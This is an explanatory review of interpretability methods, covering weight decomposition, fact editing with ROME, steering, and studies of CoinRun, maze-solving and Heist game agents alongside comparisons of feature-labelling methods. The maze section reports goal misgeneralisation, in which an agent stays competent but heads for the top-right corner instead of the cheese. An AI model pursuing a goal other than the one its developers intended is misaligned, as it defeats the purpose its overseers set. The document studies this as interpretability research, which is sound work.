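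Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as showing that VPD identifies real mechanisms inside the model. The edit is good evidence that the chosen part responds to emoticons and that writing "o" at that point changes the prediction. It is weaker evidence about the part's original role, because the edit discarded the original writing direction and so would have worked on any part that detected emoticons, whatever that part originally wrote.

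### Larger models

The developers have described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for the models people care about. Goodfire writes more cautiously in its summary that the technique will likely need further work before it scales. The low robustness after 160 steps supports Goodfire's view, as does an outside test.

Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), using a similar odd-one-out test in which random guessing scores 0.20. They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen activation feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature, using a ratio where 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing random parts.

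| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision of edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's parts were close to uninterpretable by this measure. Ignoring low importances, which had helped in the original study, left the scores near chance. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and VPD may do better with other settings or when it decomposes a whole model at once. Still, VPD would have to scale to models like these, and the results are no evidence that it is close to doing so.

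ASPD uses one sparse code both to describe the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and to determine which weight parts are active. It then trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, instead of using a training signal from the end of the network. This seems to make training easier in deep models, but ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. It therefore lacks the safeguard that exposed the six-part explanation, and its parts inherit some of the assumptions of activation methods.

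ASPD can refine what activation experiments have found. Cao and colleagues used it to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the name-choosing circuit Wang and colleagues had mapped. In one of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, Cao and colleagues found a query part and a key part that produce much of the head's attention pattern. Removing this pair from the weights largely suppressed the pattern. In another head, the best part they found responded to any token after a name, but the circuit needs one that responds to the token after a particular name.

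Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running VPD on a chosen subset of data, which would reveal only the parts of the model relevant to one topic or behaviour. This may take less compute and so make it easier to apply VPD to larger models. Sparse weight decomposition, a 2026 method by Yan and colleagues, looks for sparse representations of the weights in order to extract circuits. Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited, but did not test it.

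### Describing a single weight

If researchers train a model so that most of its weights are zero, the remaining weights may be readable without decomposition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this on weights from the feed-forward blocks of four small models. One writes Python code, and about 99 per cent of its weights are zero. Two were trained on simple stories. One of these has 98 per cent of its weights at zero, and the other is dense, meaning it was trained without this constraint. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is an ordinary dense language model.

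They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short programs to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a program, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the program applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

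They repeated this with the weight restored only where the program did not apply, and called that result the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the program applies to at most half of all positions.

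| Model | Pass on the same text | Pass on new text | Reliably pass on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These rates exclude the weights that are zero. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The last column is the most trustworthy because it allows for luck in the choice of text, and in it the sparse models score far higher than the dense ones. The rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions, but the order of the sparse and dense models stayed the same.

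Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Single weights in the dense models rarely have a large effect, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed the strict test. The programs can also express only simple patterns in nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to, say, mentions of people would fail even if its role were clear.

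The successes include details that a single label for a neuron would leave out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. Of its nine input weights, some are for one-digit numbers, some are for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and the others have different roles. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking has positive weights for words such as "whispered" and negative weights for "thought" and "believed".

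Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim emphasise that such a description is about when a weight matters, not what it computes. It is therefore closest to a selectivity claim, but a stronger one than a set of top examples can support. They tested it by removing the weight, and also checked the places where the removal should have no effect.

### Changing a stored fact

Some weight edits test a claim about one part of a model by changing that part and checking for the predicted effect. After their causal tracing pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The key is the hidden activations k at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that the block writes, W·k.

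To move the Space Needle to another city, a gradient search first finds a value v* that makes the model name that city. A rank-one addition then stores it:

W_new = W + (v* − W·k)·(C⁻¹·k)ᵀ / (kᵀ·C⁻¹·k)

The matrix C records how keys vary on ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*, as intended. For another key k2, the output changes by a fraction of the same correction:

fraction = (kᵀ·C⁻¹·k2) / (kᵀ·C⁻¹·k)

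In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) receives none of the correction and the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of it. C is meant to keep this share small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

The search chose v* to produce the new answer, so success on the edited prompt is little evidence that the block stores the fact. Better tests check whether the new answer carries over to paraphrases and whether facts about other landmarks stay the same. These tests show how well the edit works, but they do not show whether the model originally retrieved the old fact from the edited block.

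In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues examined this link by editing facts at different layers and comparing, for each fact, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit there succeeded. Tracing results added very little to what the choice of layer already predicted about an edit's success. They helped most in a variant of the editing task designed to resemble tracing more closely.

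Tracing may still have been right. If layer 6 looks up "Seattle" and the residual stream carries the answer to the output, an edit at layer 15 can overwrite the answer on the way, even though that layer played no part in the lookup. Tracing tests which states carry the answer in the original model, whereas an edit needs only a place where a new answer can still reach the output.

On any one input x, changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds the vector ΔW·x to its output, and an activation edit could add the same vector. A weight edit can therefore activate dormant pathways too. But the same ΔW applies to every input, so researchers can test whether the edit behaves as predicted on inputs they did not have in mind.

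### Adding and subtracting weights

Weight arithmetic extends the idea of steering to whole sets of weights. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then adds a multiple of the difference to the original:

W_new = W + c·(W_with − W_without)

Cao and colleagues cite a version by Fierro and Roger (2026) as one of the ways to change a model's behaviour through its parameters.

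Ordinary steering adds the same vector, c·u, at every position where the researcher applies it. Suppose the difference between the two copies is a rank-one matrix, u·vᵀ. Weight arithmetic then adds c·u·(v·x), which depends on the input x. If v·x is 1 when a user asks for an opinion and 0 when a user asks for a recipe, the edit changes the opinions but not the recipes. This could reduce side effects if training finds a suitable v.

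The method also has drawbacks that simple steering avoids. It requires two rounds of training, and the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of training examples, including incidental differences in style or length. Because the change affects many layers at once, doubling c may not double the effect.

Success would support a claim about control, but a researcher would still have to decompose or test the difference to learn which part of it mattered. The most precise edit in the emoticon experiment was also trained, and it worked without anyone having to know what its weights did.

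## Two game-playing agents studied with several methods

Researchers have applied several of these methods to each of two networks that play simple video games. Predictions about edits are easy to check in a game, because an agent that no longer detects an obstacle will run into it. Both networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Each is a policy, meaning a network that outputs a probability for each possible action. Each network receives the game as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier pictures.

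### What the CoinRun agent responds to

In CoinRun, the agent runs through randomly generated levels, past moving enemies, circular saws and lava pits, and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers until it failed fewer than one level in a hundred. The network outputs a probability for each action and a value, which estimates the agent's chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay.

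To find out which objects raise or lower the value, the group built an interface in several steps:

1. Record the activations of the third convolutional layer on a few thousand game pictures.
2. Score each activation's contribution to the value with Integrated Gradients, starting from zero activations instead of a black image.
3. Reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns without using negative numbers. Because scores can be negative, the group put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.
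4. Label each direction with the patches of game pictures that activate it most.
5. Show the scores as coloured circles over the game while the agent plays.

The group also tried applying the third step to the activations themselves. Using the scores worked better when they wanted only a few directions, because the scores require a channel to affect the value as well as respond to something. The resulting directions mostly coincided with single channels. Four of them responded, respectively, to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

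Some scores had an unexpected sign, such as a positive score for a saw. The group's best guess was that the network divides credit arbitrarily among correlated objects. For example, a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The wall's negative score would then be correct, but it would not mean that walls are bad for the agent.

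### When synthetic images fail

Ordinary feature visualisation contributed almost nothing to this investigation, because gradient ascent produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colours, other objectives, and directions instead of single channels. They also retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and with noisy pictures. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

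They suspect that the game requires too little visual skill. A network can recognise a saw from a small pattern of pixels. This shortcut works on the narrow range of pictures in the game but behaves unpredictably on the arbitrary images that gradient ascent explores. If so, the synthetic images fail for much the same reason that some activation edits do, because both test the network under conditions it did not encounter in training.

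The group used dataset examples instead, but had to find the top example separately for each position in the picture. CoinRun pictures have a fixed layout, with the agent always in the centre and two small squares in the top left corner whose shades show its speed, so one channel can serve unrelated purposes in different positions. They found that the coin direction also responds strongly to the speed square when the agent is running right at full speed. An ordinary collection of top examples could easily have missed this.

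How interpretable the channels were depended on the number of training levels. The group trained further networks on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. The average was about 20 per cent with 100 levels and 84 per cent with 100,000. The share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent. The group proposed that interpretable features arise when the training data are varied enough, but called this highly unproven. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

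### Failures, phantom objects and a test by blinding

With the interface, the group could usually understand why the agent failed a level. In one case, a moving enemy hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to change course. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy. The group chose these cases by hand, so the examples do not show how often each kind of failure occurs.

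They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value had predicted. In two of these, the network detected an object that was not there. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature and raised the value from 95 to 98 per cent. In the other, the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the saw feature, and the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour. Scoring each region of the picture might also have highlighted the yellow-brown shape, but would not have shown that the network was treating it as a coin.

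All this relied on labels and attribution scores, so the group tested two of the labels by editing weights. If v is the direction for saws, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that direction from an activation and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For example, with v = (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying the next layer's weights by P builds this removal into the network permanently. Because the directions nearly coincided with channels, the edit amounted roughly to setting one channel's outgoing weights to zero. The group then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

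| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit greatly increased collisions with the predicted object. The two edits also serve as controls for each other, since removing the enemy direction did not make the agent hit more saws, and removing the saw direction did not make it hit more enemies. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose after the enemy edit, but this may be the same effect, because enemies can turn round. Together, these results are good evidence for the mediation claim that the picture of a saw influences the agent partly through the saw direction.

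The last row, which changes only the input, shows how incomplete this account is. Making saws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the saw direction raised it by about 12, so the agent must have other ways of detecting saws. By repeating the procedure, the group reached at most about half the effect of full blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered. Both experiments were needed to show this, because the input change measures how much the agent depends on seeing saws and the edit measures how much of that dependence the group had found with the interface.

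### A maze agent with a misplaced goal

Langosco and colleagues trained the second network to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When they placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

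Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined this network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. They first studied only its behaviour. Many mazes have a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 that had such a square and had the cheese outside the area where it was placed during training. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

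Predictions based on three distances were correct in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the top right corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the time needed to reach the cheese depends on the number of steps, and straight-line distance ignores the walls. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to the cheese helps to activate the agent's pursuit of it.

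The evidence for straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two. It correlates at 0.89 with walking distance, and leaving it out of the regression lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese areas. Walking distance and distance from the corner had the expected effect in all 13, while straight-line distance had it in nine. They tested walking distance more directly by lengthening the walk in hand-edited mazes while keeping the straight-line distances fixed. The mouse then became far less likely to go for the cheese.

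These statistics support the claim that the agent's choice depends on where the cheese is. They cannot show where in the network this information travels, or whether changing it there could redirect the agent.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same team came to focus on channel 55 of this layer. They compared the activations with and without cheese and looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly but reliably weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, with no other visible effect. They also moved the cheese around and found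 eleven channels whose activations followed it.

A channel that follows the cheese may also carry other information, so the team tested the eleven channels by resampling. They ran the agent in one maze but replaced these channels' values with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

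Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes. The replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

Another measurement, averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, gave a less clear picture:

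| Resampled channels | Change in action probabilities, cheese in the same place | Change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters when resampling the cheese-tracking channels and not the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But even with the cheese in the same place, resampling the cheese-tracking channels had more effect. Turner, Mini and colleagues had expected a stronger result. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and that the average doesn't show whether a few important squares or many unimportant ones changed.

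Every resampled value comes from a real maze, but the walls represented in the eleven channels may conflict with those in the other 117, so the combination can be unnatural. This might account for some of the 11 per cent.

### Subtracting the cheese

The comparison that led to channel 55 began as an attempt to steer the network. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference between the activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at the starting square trivially restores the activations without cheese, so the team tested subtracting it wherever the mouse went. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the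 network.

Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, proposed that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would have little effect because the network already detects the cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The team found that vectors did transfer this way, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector gave exactly the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, though in others the behaviour differed.

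The team also made a vector for the top right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached further up. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. For either vector, only adding or only subtracting it would have given a misleading idea of how far it controlled the agent.

### Retargeting the agent with one number

In the most striking edit, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for a chosen place in the maze, and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went towards that place and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned the value by hand, based on its effect in one maze.

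To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and computed a score for the direct route to it:

path score = (p1 · p2 · … · pn)^(1/n)

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities of taking each correct step. The root makes long and short routes comparable, but the score is therefore not a success rate. If the probability is 0.647 at each of ten steps, the path score is also 0.647, but the mouse has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of following the route without a wrong step, though it may still arrive after a detour.

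| Edit, on mazes of 13 by 13 squares | Average path score |
|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55 set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
| One activation in each of the eleven channels set to +1.0 | 0.695 |

Retargeting worked reliably in the upper right of a maze and less well elsewhere. Path scores were lower for targets further from the route between the starting square and the top right corner, and lower in larger mazes. However, when the team divided each score by the unedited agent's score for the same square, they found that the edit helped at every distance from the route.

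Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits that track the cheese. This is plausible and fits the finding that the CoinRun agent had other ways to detect saws. But the edits may have been poor imitations of cheese. Real cheese changes several neighbouring activations in each channel by different amounts, while the edit changed one. Copying the activations of all eleven channels from a run with cheese on the target square would separate the two explanations, because any remaining difference from the effect of real cheese would have to come from outside those channels.

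The edits support the control claim that changing these channels can steer the mouse, but only within limits. An edit to channel 42, for instance, steered the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Together with the resampling test, the edits also support the mediation claim that the cheese's position affects the mouse's action through these channels. Turner, Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels.

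In the comments under the team's post, a reader asked why they had described channel 55 as part of the agent's "motivation" to seek cheese, rather than simply as a belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that "motivation" was shorthand for any part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese when there is any. The edits can't distinguish between these interpretations, because a false belief about the cheese and a new desire to be somewhere would send the mouse along the same route. The hiding explanation, which correctly predicted when the vector would transfer, fits the reader's interpretation slightly better.

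### Later work on the maze agent

Another researcher looked for the misplaced goal in the same network's last convolutional layer, near the output. He compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the direction to the cheese from up to right, and looked for the channels whose activations changed most. Several channels appeared to signal a direction. One of them, channel 73, had a high total activation when the path to the cheese led right.

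The first comparison used decision squares in mazes with the cheese in its training area. When this channel's total was above 30, the cheese was to the right in 98 per cent of cases, and the mouse went right just as often. When the cheese was outside that area and the total was above 30, the cheese was to the right in only 33 per cent of cases, but the mouse still went right in 98 per cent. The channel was then mostly signalling the way to the corner, and the final layers still used that signal. This suggests that the choice between cheese and corner is at least partly made before the final layers, a step that the 2023 study had left open.

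An ablation set channel 121, the corresponding channel for "up", to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent without the edit. The channel clearly pushes the mouse upwards, but this does not show that the edit repaired the goal, because weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Zeroing 16 important channels in another maze changed the action probabilities a lot but left the mouse heading for the cheese, so the information is probably spread over many channels.

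Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same network using saliency maps and pictures of its activations, but did not edit them. They confirmed the preference for the top right, mostly using single mazes. Without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of over 80 per cent in one maze. In another, where the route to the corner led left, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent, so the preference isn't simply for moving up.

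Trim and Grayston's results also show how a method can miss information. When they looked at the first layer one channel at a time, they found channels for walls, paths and corners but none for the cheese. When they grouped the positions by their values across all channels at once, the cheese stood out. At the layer containing channel 55, the groups were too confused for them to interpret. The earlier team had succeeded at that layer by moving the cheese and watching single channels, because they knew what had changed in the input and therefore what to look for.

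The 2024 post *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested how far the influence of cheese extends, using the same network in mazes without inner walls. Adding cheese strongly changed the agent's movements nearby but hardly affected them further away. Probes could still detect whether there was cheese anywhere in the maze, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90 per cent at the output. Cheese changed the later layers' activations most when the agent was next to it, and this effect had mostly faded by about four squares away along the diagonal.

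The probes were expected to fail in later layers when the cheese was too far away to matter, but they succeeded. This clearly shows that a network can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. The local effect agrees with the 2023 finding that closeness matters. It adds no support to the doubtful claim that straight-line distance has a separate role, because without walls, cheese that is close in a straight line is almost always a short walk away.

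### An agent with several goals

Researchers later studied how an agent chooses between several targets. In the game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks, and then reach a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers, similar to the CoinRun network, and looked for channels dedicated to each object, like the cheese channels.

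In a simple maze with one object at the end, the same channels were active whichever object it was, but at different levels. As the agent walked through the maze, the average activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers did not separate the objects either.

The researchers then put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52 per cent of the time. Steering this agent with difference vectors was far less effective, although one such vector, the cheese vector, had worked in the maze study.

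They explain the results by spatial gating. Strongly negative activations mark regions that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent should pursue another key. The explanation works less well for the red key, since subtracting a constant should make the activations resemble an earlier stage.

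In a more specific test, the researchers set activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When the researchers shuffled the objects, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Zeroing activations gives better evidence for gating than adding a constant, because zero is within their normal range, while the constant moves the whole layer into an unusual state.

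Gating differs from what Turner, Mini and colleagues found in the maze agent, where the positive values in channel 55 marked the cheese. They could still retarget the mouse almost as well after replacing the channel's negative values with a uniform background. The Heist result limits how far their account generalises but does not refute it, because the game, the architecture and the training all differed. Most of the Heist results also come from one saved stage of training, and the roles of individual channels changed between stages.

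## Tests that compare the methods directly

The researchers who studied the game-playing agents mostly used their methods in turn, one to suggest a hypothesis and another to test it. This doesn't show which method does a given job better. Other researchers have put different methods through the same test. Zimmermann and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders. Many of the newer comparisons use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, because one SAE supplies thousands of features that researchers can label, remove and amplify. Which method does better depends on the kind of claim being tested.

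### Labels from causes and labels from effects

A researcher can label a feature by what activates it or by what it does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two approaches on about 12,000 features from four language models. Most were SAE features, and the rest were single neurons. A language model wrote every label, but from different evidence:

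- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj uses the words that the feature's direction points to in the model's vocabulary. It reads the weights and needs only one matrix multiplication.
- TokenChange uses the words whose scores change most when the researcher amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text.

The researchers then tested every label in two ways. The input test checks a selectivity claim. A language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. The output test checks a control claim. The researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote, and did the same with two random features. A second language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

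MaxAct labels usually did better on the input test, and the two kinds of output-based label usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests, with one exception. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. The exception was the input test for neurons, where a more elaborate version of MaxAct did best. This was expected, because it wrote many labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted activations.

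Both tests are lenient. A label such as "sport" could pass the input test for a feature that responds only to tennis, and in the other test a vague label may be enough to distinguish a feature's texts from those of two random features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer label gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Some of the gain from combining evidence may therefore come from the labels being longer.

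They compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 SAE features by hand, using only labels that had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described complementary aspects of the feature. One such feature responds to sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For another 23, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues later found a smaller share of unrelated pairs, about 7 per cent, but the two groups sorted their pairs differently.

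Researchers can also use output labels to find activating inputs that a dataset lacks. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B and wrote test inputs using the words these features promote or suppress. The inputs activated 576 of the features. However, for 73 per cent of these, the successful input was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such an input shows that a feature can activate, but it is little evidence that the feature does anything when the model reads ordinary text.

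### Labelling image features on a blank picture

The photographs that most activate a feature often also show things that merely appear alongside what it detects, a problem Olah and colleagues had hoped to avoid with synthetic images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) edited activations instead. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, two models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white picture, added one SAE feature's direction to the activations at every position, and asked the language model to describe the picture. They then used whatever it described, such as branches, as the feature's label.

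For comparison, the same language model wrote labels from the five photographs that activated the feature most, with either a heatmap of the feature's activity or a mask over the inactive parts. A hybrid method showed the model the photographs while adding the feature's direction.

To test a label, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures of it and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature. They also calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that one of these pictures activated the feature more than a random photograph did (0.5 is chance).

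| Evidence for the label | AUROC, Gemma 3 | Activation, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 | Activation, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white picture | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| Top photographs with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.775 | 0.183 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.833 | 0.252 |

Steering alone did worst on these measures, though it did far better than random vectors of the same size. It did about as well as photographs on another measure, the overlap between the region where the feature is active and the region that the label describes. The hybrid scored best or joint best on every measure. The two methods were also useful for checking each other, because labels from photographs tended to be better when the steering label agreed with them.

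Steering helped most with features that respond to backgrounds. One feature seems to respond to flowering branches, but its top photographs led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between the two methods. In each model, labels from photographs with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features that steering had labelled as background. Using masks instead of heatmaps reduced this number to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduced it only to 116 and 117.

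Covering the irrelevant parts of the photographs therefore did much more to prevent this error than steering did. The 300 features can't show how common the error is, because the researchers chose them for their large differences.

All the measures in this study test what activates a feature. Although the method edits activations, its labels therefore support only claims about selectivity. They don't show that the image encoder's later layers need the feature to process an ordinary photograph.

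### From detecting a concept to affecting the output

A feature can have a correct label but no effect on the output, like h1 in the small invented network. The practical question is how common such features are.

They are not rare among the SAE features that Arad and colleagues sampled from Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 100 from every layer. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of each model, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. This pattern makes sense if early layers recognise what is in the text, middle layers process it, and late layers choose the next word.

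The output score, which measures how far amplifying a feature promotes its own top words, also predicted which features were good for steering. The researchers computed the score from a single short prompt, then counted how many of these words appeared in longer steered texts. Texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these words across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Because both measurements count the same words after amplifying the same feature, the result is mainly evidence that a short steering test predicts the outcome of a longer one.

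A few features scored high on both input and output, but amplifying even these tended to promote words that often follow their top word, rather than the top word itself. For example, amplifying a feature whose top word is "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses", as if "contact" had just appeared in the text.

Later work on feature selection also found that activation statistics are a poor guide to which features control behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to produce it. In image classification, Chatzoudis and Li (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, improved accuracy by up to 4.12 per cent by amplifying whichever features were active on a picture. In an experiment to find the upper limit, amplifying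 only selected features gave gains of up to 21.44 per cent. The features that matter most for reconstructing an activation are therefore not always the ones that help with the task.

### One feature, many effects

A feature may affect the output strongly and still have a different effect in every context. To measure this, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the results. For a context c, the effect is the list of changes in the scores of all possible next words:

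Δ(c) = scores without the feature − scores with it

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so errors in the reconstruction don't count as effects of the feature. The first measure of consistency is

agreement = average over all pairs of contexts a ≠ b of cos(Δ(a), Δ(b))

Agreement is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same proportions. It can be near 0 because the effects point in unrelated directions, or because removal raises the scores of certain words in half the contexts and lowers them in the other half. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested for opposite effects along one line, for a few distinct clusters, and for effects that stay within a small number of directions.

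The study compared two groups of features in three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2 2B. One group helps the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. The other is active when the model follows a pattern in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats the start of it, the model has to supply the next word in the string.

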